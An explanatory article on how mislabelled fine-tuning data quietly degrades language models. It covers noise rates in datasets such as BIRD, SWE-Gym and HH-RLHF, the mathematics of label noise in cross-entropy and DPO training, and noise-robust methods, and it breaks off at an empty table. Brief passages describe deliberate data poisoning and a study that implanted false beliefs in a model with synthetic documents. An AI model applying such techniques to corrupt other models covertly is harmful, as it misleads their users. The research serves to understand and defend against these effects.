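# Fine-tuning on mislabelled data: how label errors degrade a model's behaviour unnoticed

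## What a label is in fine-tuning, and how labels go wrong

Fine-tuning means further training a machine learning model that has already learned from a large body of general data. Today the model is usually a large language model, which writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Its first training gives it grammar, facts and a wide range of skills. Fine-tuning then adjusts its numerical parameters on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, answers customers in a certain style, sorts medical notes or writes database queries.

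Each of those examples has a label, which marks what counts as right. A label is wrong when it departs from the standard the trainers meant to apply, and a dataset's noise rate is the share of its labels that are wrong. The training procedure has access only to the labels, not to the standard, so it trains the model towards wrong labels just as it does towards right ones.

### Three training methods and their labels

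Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers, making it more likely to produce those answers. The label is the whole answer. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained a small model to advise students who want to study abroad. One answer in the training set wrongly told international students in Australia that they might be eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after twelve months in the country. A correct answer would have said that they generally cannot join Medicare and must buy Overseas Student Health Cover as a condition of their visa. In classification tasks, the label is a single word, such as "toxic" or "neutral".

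Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, a documentation page for a fine-tuning library, gives an example in which a user asks what to do about a hole in their trousers. The record stores "Fix the hole." in the field for the chosen reply and another reply in the field for the rejected one. In a mislabelled version, the two replies are swapped. Some developers use such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to score well. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO). *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In both methods, the label consists only of which reply is in which field, so a labelling error completely reverses the preference.

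In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times with no answer to imitate. A program checks each attempt against an answer key, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. If the problem is 17 × 6 and someone has typed 112 into the key instead of 102, correct attempts get no reward and any wrong attempt that ends in 112 is rewarded.

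For programming tasks the key is a set of hidden tests, and it can be wrong in less obvious ways. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose test calls a private method that the task description never mentions, so a programmer could fix the fault properly and still fail. A wrong key differs from a faulty checking program, such as one that does not recognise 0.5 as 1/2, although both corrupt the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) treats checker faults as mostly fixable engineering problems and wrong annotations as harder to fix.

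### Chance, pattern and disagreement

Write ρ(x) for the probability that the label on input x is wrong. If ρ is the same for every example, the errors are random: a worker's finger slips on one item in fifty, whatever the item. Errors can also depend on the class. Annotators might miss a tenth of toxic comments and yet almost never mark a harmless one as toxic. Or they can depend on the particular input, as when an annotator judges short questions well and long legal ones badly. Class-dependent and input-dependent errors are both systematic, in that they follow a pattern. (Gupta and Joshi draw the line elsewhere. In their survey of RLVR an error counts as random if it is independent of the question and the response once the true verdict is fixed, which takes in errors that depend only on the class.)

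Why the distribution matters is easiest to see from a decomposition that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give for the average training loss, the quantity that training pushes down. On input x it equals

(1 − ρ(x)) × (loss against the true label) + ρ(x) × (loss against a wrong label).

If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, the true label keeps 95% of the weight everywhere. If the same number of errors all fall on one topic that makes up 5% of the data, the model learns that topic entirely from wrong answers. Pan and colleagues argue that preference data mostly have input-dependent errors, because complicated or ambiguous prompts draw less consistent judgments, while many of the standard corrections assume that error rates are uniform within a class.

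You can't tell the pattern of an annotator's mistakes from their accuracy either. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators whose accuracy stayed fixed while the pattern of their mistakes changed. In one version, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other options. In another, they favoured the neighbouring option four to one. In a third, each annotator had a fixed offset, so the annotator and the true answer together determined the wrong answer exactly.

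All of this assumes a true label, and sometimes there isn't one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an ordinary example in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither is mistaken. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, scores responses separately on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version reduces the four scores to a single "chosen" mark. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that wherever helpfulness and safety conflict, this reduction forces a choice between them. A developer with other priorities could in good faith mark the other response as chosen.

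Some labels are hard to classify as either errors or considered differences of view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on the questions they are asked and make up a response on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

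Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a workable test for cases where a model's answer differs from the recorded label. The reviewer checks the written guideline. If it clearly supports the model's answer, the label is wrong. If the guideline is incomplete or contradicts itself, it needs to be fixed. If only a new criterion could decide the case, relabelling will not settle it. The test requires a written guideline, which many preference datasets lack.

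In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, usually to produce one particular behaviour while leaving the model's other behaviour looking normal. A broken script that corrupts only one product's records can accidentally leave a dataset in much the same state.

### Where wrong labels come from

People who label data are often tired, inattentive or short of the knowledge the task needs, and Pan and colleagues list all three as causes of label errors. Accuracy varies widely between labellers. In one public dataset that Ghiasvand and colleagues used, 203 crowd workers marked sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and their accuracy ranged from 20% to 98%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the least accurate workers may have confused the two labels or labelled very few sentences.

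Competent raters also make mistakes when a bad answer looks good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but false ones among the common faults of preference data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found that some responses in HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded responses, had received the top mark for helpfulness despite containing invented citations and wrong calendar dates. They suspect that raters rewarded the polish. These errors are systematic, so adding raters with the same preferences would not average them out.

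Sometimes the labelling instructions are at fault. Tai and Li compare two agreement scores for a codebook, a written set of labelling rules, on how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement between annotators and 0 means no more than chance. The original team reached 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement, while independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The codebook apparently left out some of what the original team knew, and a new contractor would be missing the same knowledge. Labels added later, for a purpose the material was not organised for, have a related weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) attributes the errors in a collection of scanned documents to non-specialists who put category tags on papers indexed for litigation.

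Language models now do much of this labelling, and they make errors too. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, had nine models label text from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive speech. Models did better when their own account of the concept was already close to the dataset's definition. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the initial mistakes. The models' stated confidence was about the same whether they used the right definition or a wrong one, so a developer could not use it to identify the bad labels.

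When a model writes whole answers, it can invent facts, as happened in Hosen's study-abroad data. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced all 2,676 conversations from question templates that a script filled with random combinations of degree, university and country. Some of the questions were about programmes that do not exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, and the model supplied entry requirements for them anyway.

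Labels also go out of date. Admission requirements and visa rules change often, as Hosen notes, so an answer that was correct when written can become wrong. Most of the errors in Hosen's sample were fabrications, however, and good measurements of how much of a training set is out of date are hard to find.

Faults in the software that moves labels can also corrupt them. If a conversion script swaps the columns for chosen and rejected replies, it reverses the preference in every record it processes, but each record still looks well formed. One documented software fault affected the UltraFeedback dataset. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the dataset by score and found that some of the top responses had scathing written critiques next to a score of 10, the highest possible. Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Other developers had already been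 training on the data, and the contradiction was visible only to someone who read the critique and the score together.

### Measured error rates

The most careful figures come from checking items one at a time. BIRD is a training set for turning plain English questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang drew a random sample of 600 items from it. One author proposed corrections where needed, a second checked them independently, and they repeated this until the check passed. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Earlier studies had already put BIRD's error rate above 50%, so the high rate is not peculiar to this sample. However, database queries are unusually error-prone labels because everyday questions are vague about exactly what to count.

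Zhang and colleagues found something similar in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. They used two families of language models to look for tests that would reject a correct fix, and confirmed a suspicion only when a concrete alternative fix failed the test. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such test. A model judged whether the alternative fix was reasonable. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect test conditions without knowing the model's verdicts, both agreed that the task left the point open in 33. The tests also often accepted wrong fixes. Even on tasks the audit had cleared, about a quarter of the distinct solutions that passed the tests were wrong. SWE-Gym's creators had checked that the reference fix passed the tests and the original code failed them, which does not catch either problem.

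Answer keys for mathematics questions have been checked less systematically. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of one training set found wrong answers for nearly all the questions that looked easy but were marked "hard" and had no worked solution. They had been marked "hard" because no correct solution could match the key. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model trained on science and mathematics questions, also reports wrong keys. The developers had another model solve the questions again. Its first solution matched about 80% of the keys, and repeated attempts confirmed some of the rest. The unconfirmed keys could be wrong, but they could just as easily be correct answers to hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a 2023 collection of verdicts on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

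Hosen checked a random sample of 40 supervised fine-tuning answers and found factual errors in 28% to 40% of them, depending on how strictly one counts. Because the sample was small and only one model judged the answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

Label error rates are hardest to estimate for preference data. There are at least three recent estimates for HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies that Anthropic released in 2022. Song and colleagues used a model to judge 1,490 random training pairs, each shown next to a similar pair that conflicted with it, and the model faulted 14.9%. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a reward model that disagreed with 25% of the human labels it was trained on. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model finds implausible, and it flagged 39%.

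These figures count disagreements between people and a model, so they aren't error rates in the sense that BIRD's 62% is. Models also disagree with each other. When Song and colleagues gave pairs from the HH-RLHF test set to three model judges, any two of them agreed on only 60% to 68%. Estimates for UltraFeedback also depend on the method. Cleanlab flagged 6% of it, while Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model reversed the ranking in roughly 20% to 30% of pairs, though the two responses in some of those pairs may be nearly identical in quality. It seems safe to say that a large preference dataset contains thousands of reversed labels, but we probably can't give a precise percentage without first deciding what the annotators were supposed to prefer.

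### What "silent" means

Developers quickly notice some label errors, such as a swapped column that makes a model rude to everyone. A label error does silent damage when the model's behaviour gets worse while the measures its developers watch stay level or improve. Those measures are typically the training loss, the score on a held-out set (labelled examples kept out of training), the average reward and a few standard benchmarks.

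Hosen's model is a small, clear example. Five scripts checked the training data for format, duplicates, repetition, balance of topics and length, but not for factual accuracy, and found almost no problems. Training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.34. On held-out prompts, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the reference answers than those of the starting model (the same model before fine-tuning). But a judge from another model family, which wasn't told which model wrote each answer, preferred the starting model on 23 of 50 prompts and the fine-tuned one on 9. Hosen then checked the most sensitive of the disputed answers against official sources and found four confident factual errors from the fine-tuned model and none from the starting model. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The closeness score was misleading because Gemini had written the held-out reference answers too,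 so the score measured resemblance to Gemini's answers, whether or not they were true.

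## How wrong target answers act in supervised fine-tuning

Hosen's training loss fell while the model picked up invented admission rules because the loss measures only how well a model predicts the recorded answers. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a recorded answer made up of tokens (words or word fragments) y₁, y₂, … y_T, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)],

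where p is the probability the model gives to each recorded token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average of this quantity over the dataset.

### The model learns how often each label occurs

Suppose that a group of inputs look alike to the model, and that a share q of them carry label A while the rest carry label B. If the model gives A the probability m, its average loss on the group is

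−q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives q/m = (1 − q)/(1 − m), so m = q. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of the labels, errors included. This holds for any number of possible answers, because the loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels' frequencies and the model's probabilities, which is zero only when the two match.

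Now let p be the probability that A is the right label for an input, and let random errors flip labels at rate e. A label of A can arise in two ways. Either A was right and the label survived, with probability p(1 − e), or B was right and an error flipped it, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives

learned probability = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.2, the model learns 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.77. The top answer is still A, but the model is less confident in it. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the learned probability's distance from 0.5 is (1 − 2e) times the original distance. A noise rate of 20% shrinks every margin to 60% of its size and a rate of 40% shrinks it to a fifth, but the top answer stays the same as long as e is below one half. A test that counts correct top answers would therefore show no change, while a developer who sends every prediction below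 0.8 to a human reviewer would have to send many more.

Systematic errors can affect more than half the labels in a slice (a subset of inputs that share a feature) while staying rare overall. For example, if a dataset of 10,000 customer complaints includes 100 about one product, and a faulty script flips 80 of those 100 labels, the noise rate is 0.8% for the dataset but 80% for the product. For that product, the formula gives the right answer a probability of (1 − 1.6) × 0.95 + 0.8 = 0.23, so the model gets its complaints wrong, fairly confidently. This can only happen if something in the text, such as the product's name, distinguishes these complaints from the others. Otherwise the model would treat them like the rest, and the 80 errors would have little effect.

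Ghiasvand and colleagues tested what happens as the share of wrong labels passes one half. They fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large, which has 780 million parameters, on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Three simulated annotators labelled separate parts of the data. When two of them were right 90% of the time and the third only 10%, about 37% of the labels were wrong, and the model scored 75.1%, against 77.8% with clean labels. With half the labels wrong it scored 52.0%. With about 63% wrong it scored 26.3%, roughly what a good model would score if you swapped each of its answers.

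When a question has more than two options, wrong labels outnumber the right ones only if enough of them fall on the same option. On a four-option science dataset with the same 63% of labels wrong, spreading the errors evenly gave each wrong option about 21% of the labels and the right one 37%. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 61.4%. When the errors favoured the neighbouring option, that option had about 42% of the labels, more than the right answer, so the formula predicts a reversal. The model still scored 57.8%. Training lasted only 200 steps, and the starting model probably leaned towards the right answers already. The formula describes the result of long training on plenty of data, and a short run can stop well before reaching it.

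### Shared patterns first, individual errors later

Each example moves the model's weights in proportion to how badly the model predicts its label. If the model gives the recorded label a probability m, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's score is m − 1. Early in training, thousands of correct examples move the weights in the same direction, while scattered errors move them in different directions and largely cancel out. Once the model fits the correct examples, m is close to 1 for them and their gradients are small. For the mislabelled examples, m is still close to 0, so their gradients stay near full size. From then on, training mostly fits the errors one by one.

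In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to add four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong total, with every digit different from the true one. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct totals for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those totals. After about step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong ones. By the end it reproduced almost all the errors but still added new numbers almost perfectly, so testing it on new sums would not have revealed the problem.

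The model had also retained the correct totals. Du and colleagues decoded the first digit of the answer from the model's intermediate layers. On the memorised errors, the third of the four layers yielded the correct digit about half the time and the memorised wrong one about a tenth of the time. The wrong digit became dominant only in the last layer. The researchers tested noise rates of 2% to 10% and expect generalisation to collapse eventually at higher rates. They also point out that in grokking the order is reversed, and a model memorises first and generalises much later.

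Systematic errors follow a pattern, so a model can learn them early in training. If eighty labels for one product contain the same mistake, for example, the model can learn it along with everything else it learns about that product. Stopping training early therefore protects mainly against scattered errors.

More epochs (passes through the data) give a model more time to memorise wrong labels. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a medium-sized model for 1,000 steps instead of 200 on science questions with mostly wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1%. The drop is small, but more training on clean labels would normally raise accuracy.

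The number of trainable parameters limits how many separate errors a model can store. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, freezes each original d × k weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, with r small. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that such a correction cannot fit every possible assignment of labels once the number of examples is well above r(d + k − r). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,472, compared with nearly 17 million for full fine-tuning. But many fine-tuning datasets have only a few thousand examples, fewer than the limit for a single matrix, so the theorem does not apply to them.

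The experimental evidence on LoRA is mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. In the paper's own comparison, LoRA had no advantage. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) notes that the limited capacity that helps LoRA resist wrong labels also hinders learning from correct ones.

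### Scores at 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* is the broadest recent experiment on wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), each on the same three tasks. For sentiment, they flipped review labels between positive and negative. For question answering, they replaced the right answer with one from another question, and for English-to-French translation they substituted an unrelated French sentence. They evaluated all models on the same clean tests. For comparison, they also trained models on data with correct labels but typing errors in about a tenth of the words in the affected inputs.

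| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% of inputs with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
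| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

F1 measures the overlap in words with the reference answer, and BLEU the overlap in short phrases with a reference translation.

GPT-2's accuracy on sentiment falls by only 0.6 points when a fifth of the labels are wrong. A developer could easily put such a small drop down to chance and miss the label errors. Accuracy collapses when the share of wrong labels rises from 30% to 40%.

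By the mixing formula, even 40% noise should leave the top answers unchanged. One possible reason for the fall is that real datasets have few close matches for any one input. If a prediction rested on just five similar training reviews, most of the five would be mislabelled about 6% of the time at a noise rate of 20%, and about 32% of the time at 40%. The translation scores of the two larger models barely change, perhaps because thousands of unrelated French sentences have little in common for a model to learn.

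The 40% figures probably overstate the harm from random errors. According to an appendix, GPT-2's 75.5% came from flipping the labels of examples chosen by their estimated influence on the model, while flipping labels at random gave 82.3%.

Llama-2's scores don't fall steadily as the share of wrong labels rises. On sentiment it does better with 30% of labels wrong than with none, and on question answering it drops to 52.2 at 30% and recovers to 73.9 at 40%. Chance variation between training runs may explain this. In repeats of the 40% sentiment experiment with three other random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements of training, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so differences between neighbouring cells in the table mean little. A developer who ran only the first of these seeds would have concluded that the labels were fine.

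Typing errors did almost no harm, and scores sometimes rose slightly. This makes sense because a misspelt review still has the right label, so the model still learns the right answer. GPT-2's jump from 35.5 to 44.0 on question answering is far out of line with the other results, and I would not rely on it.

The researchers also compared the internal activity of models trained on clean and on noisy data, layer by layer. Early layers generally stayed similar, while later layers, which carry more information about the answer, diverged most. The models' attention over the input words changed little. On a similarity scale where 1 means two models arrange the test inputs the same way internally, clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while models trained on noisy data scored between 0.11 and 0.42. There was some drift even on inputs whose predictions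 had not changed. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, the final layer's similarity was 0.61 on those inputs and 0.26 on inputs whose predictions had changed. Measuring accuracy therefore detects only part of the change that wrong labels cause in a model, and detects it late.

All three models are small or old by current standards (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023), and the tasks are simple. The broad contrast between wrong labels and messy inputs probably holds for current models, but the noise rate at which scores collapse may not.

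### Wrong answers in free text

The loss counts every token in a written answer, including the correct ones around an error. If a 300-word solution contains one arithmetic mistake, most of what the model learns from it is still sound.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Its best test accuracy was 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, 19% after training on a larger model's solutions that all ended in wrong answers, and 23% after training on the larger model's correct solutions. They think the larger model's text was easier to learn from because it resembled what Gemma would write itself. They also read 10 of the solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in 6, whereas 4 of 10 solutions with correct answers were fundamentally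 flawed and had reached the right number by luck. Checking only the final answers would have mislabelled much of this reasoning, marking some mostly sound solutions as wrong and some flawed ones as correct.

Fine-tuning on solutions that were wrong throughout made the model much less accurate. The researchers had the larger model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with the correct ones. Accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The starting model had scored 12% without worked examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning brought no improvement when three quarters of the solutions were flawed.

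A false statement of fact contains no such sound steps for a model to learn. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each of several false claims, such as the claim that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web text. The model then used the false temperature even when it wasn't asked about it, for example when writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against it over four turns. The model easily gave up only claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

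The researchers planted these claims deliberately and in bulk, and a few stray errors would have much less effect. In their tests, a false claim typically took hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A claim's plausibility to the starting model was a good predictor of whether training would implant it. Accidental errors may well follow the same pattern, which would be a problem because human reviewers are most likely to miss plausible errors. Fine-tuning on conversations also implanted the claims, though less strongly when the loss was computed only on the assistant's replies, as is usual.

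Warnings inside the training documents gave little protection. In one version, each document opened by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the opening also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could easily recognise the warnings and tell that the documents were false, but training still implanted the claims.

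In one variant that did work, the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true, then removed the instruction for testing. The model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If developers leave doubtful answers in a training set, a note saying "unverified" may not neutralise them.

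### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who knows the probability of each kind of label error can correct for them during training. Loss correction uses a noise matrix T, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. The method multiplies the model's probabilities by T before comparing them with the labels. For two classes with 20% random flips, this turns the model's probability m into 0.6m + 0.2. To match an observed frequency of 0.77, the model must learn m = (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.95, which is the true value.

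The correction assumes that T is right and applies everywhere. For the product whose labels were 80% wrong, the observed frequency of the right answer was 0.23. A developer who believed that the whole dataset had 20% random errors would get m = (0.23 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.05, so the correction would make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

Estimating label errors usually requires some trusted labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) adjusts the loss separately for each type of mistake that language models make when they mark names in text. This raised F1 scores by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points on four datasets, but measuring how common each type of mistake is requires a small set of clean labels. Other methods keep the labels as they are and use a loss that limits the penalty for any one example, so that a single wrong label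 has less effect on the model.

Small-loss selection leaves out examples that still have a high loss early in training, because models tend to fit correct examples first and the rest may be mislabelled. However, correct but unusual examples also have high losses, so the method removes some of them too. In the slice where a script had flipped 80 of 100 labels, the 20 correct ones would look like the errors, and the method could remove the examples that contradict the script.

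In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) had the model check the data before it was fine-tuned. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after repeated rounds of reasoning and reflection. If both answers agree with the recorded label, the example stays. Otherwise the model answers again with similar trusted examples in its prompt, and a review step combines the candidate answers into a new label. The method then keeps the half of these relabelled examples on which the model was most confident. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, Llama-3.1 8B scored 65.3% before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with 30%, 50% and 70% label noise reduced that to 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3%. With RobustFT, the scores at the same noise levels were 68.2%, 68.0% and 67.6%.

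Those gains depend on a starting model that can already answer most of the questions. On anything the model can't know, such as a company's new refund policy, its disagreement with a label would be weak evidence that the label is wrong. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler approach in which the model selected the good examples itself. At 30% noise, this approach scored 59.1%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

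REALM, the 2026 method for which Ghiasvand and colleagues built their simulated annotators, attributes errors to people instead of to individual examples. It gives each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1 and, for a task with K possible labels, models the probability of a recorded label as

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K.

With two labels and β = 1 − 2e, REALM's formula is the same as the mixing formula, except that training estimates a separate noise rate for each annotator along with the model's parameters. Labels from an annotator whose β falls towards zero have almost no effect. On PIQA with 63% of the labels wrong, ordinary fine-tuning had reversed the model's answers, but REALM scored 76.5%. It probably found the one reliable annotator because the starting model already agreed with that annotator more often than with the other two.

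With real crowd workers, the gains were smaller but still substantial. REALM raised a medium-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% at identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment. The researchers had drawn the labels from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, which suits a method that relies on differences between workers. REALM made almost no difference (62.5% against 62.1%) on an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

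REALM needs a record of who labelled what and a fixed list of possible labels, so it doesn't apply to free text. It also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every question within a task. An otherwise careful annotator who misunderstands the rules for one product would keep a high β, and the wrong labels for that product would go into training at nearly full weight. If a single script or language model produced all the labels, the method would have no differences between annotators to use.

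## How reversed comparisons act in preference training

In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong label trains the model to imitate a bad answer. In preference training, a reversed pair trains the model toward the bad answer and also away from the good one. The amount of harm depends on how the training method converts a choice between two replies into a numerical training signal.

### From comparisons to rewards

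Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every reply to a prompt has a numerical reward r, and that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 2.20, it is 0.9. In general, a preference probability p implies a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

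A reward model estimates r. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, and they train it to lower

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty.

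DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the fact that the language model with the best balance of reward and drift gives a reply y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the reply and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

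loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Each term inside the brackets measures how much more likely training has made a reply. This term multiplied by β acts as the reply's implied reward.

### What one reversed pair does

To lower this loss, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × w × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)),

which makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight w is σ(implied reward of the rejected reply − implied reward of the chosen reply), or the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. For a reversed pair the step has the same form, but it raises the worse reply and lowers the better one.

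At the start of training every implied reward is zero, so w is 0.5 for all pairs and a reversed pair cancels one similar correct pair. If the model later favours the better reply with probability 0.9, correct labels have a weight of 0.1 and reversed ones 0.9, so one reversed pair cancels nine correct ones. Wrong labels also gain weight this way in supervised fine-tuning.

As in supervised fine-tuning, long training makes the model's probabilities match the label frequencies. If people prefer the better reply in a pair with probability 0.9, and 20% of labels are reversed at random, the mixing formula gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74 that the label favours that reply. A model that matches this has a gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, compared with log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for clean labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li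 and Yuan, 2026) derives the general formula for this gap, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the recorded label favours the better reply.

Clear-cut preferences lose the most:

| Pairs reversed at random | Gap for a true preference of 0.9 | Gap for a true preference of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 2.19 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.40 |

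With clean labels, a nearly unanimous preference produces a reward gap three times as large as an ordinary strong preference does. Reversing 20% of the pairs reduces that ratio to about 1.3, because no reply can then appear to be preferred more than 80% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels would still rank the replies correctly, but it would score a dangerous answer only slightly below a clumsy one.

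The smaller gap also weakens the effect on the language model. DPO multiplies the odds of the better reply against the worse one by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, clean labels would multiply the odds in the example by 81, while labels with 20% reversed would multiply them by about 8. The model still changes in the right direction, so a developer may see an improvement without realising it could have been much larger.

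### How far win rates fall

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much reversed comparisons harm preference training in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and two datasets, the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and the pairs of Reddit post summaries in TL;DR. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies to get a starting model. They then trained it on the pairs as published and, in separate runs, with 20% or 40% of the pairs reversed at random. GPT-5 compared the resulting replies with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts, so a win rate of 50% would mean that preference training had not improved the replies.

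To test each reward model, the researchers generated 20 replies to each prompt with the starting model, used the reward model to pick one, and compared it with the starting model's default reply.

| Method | Model and dataset | No added reversals | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
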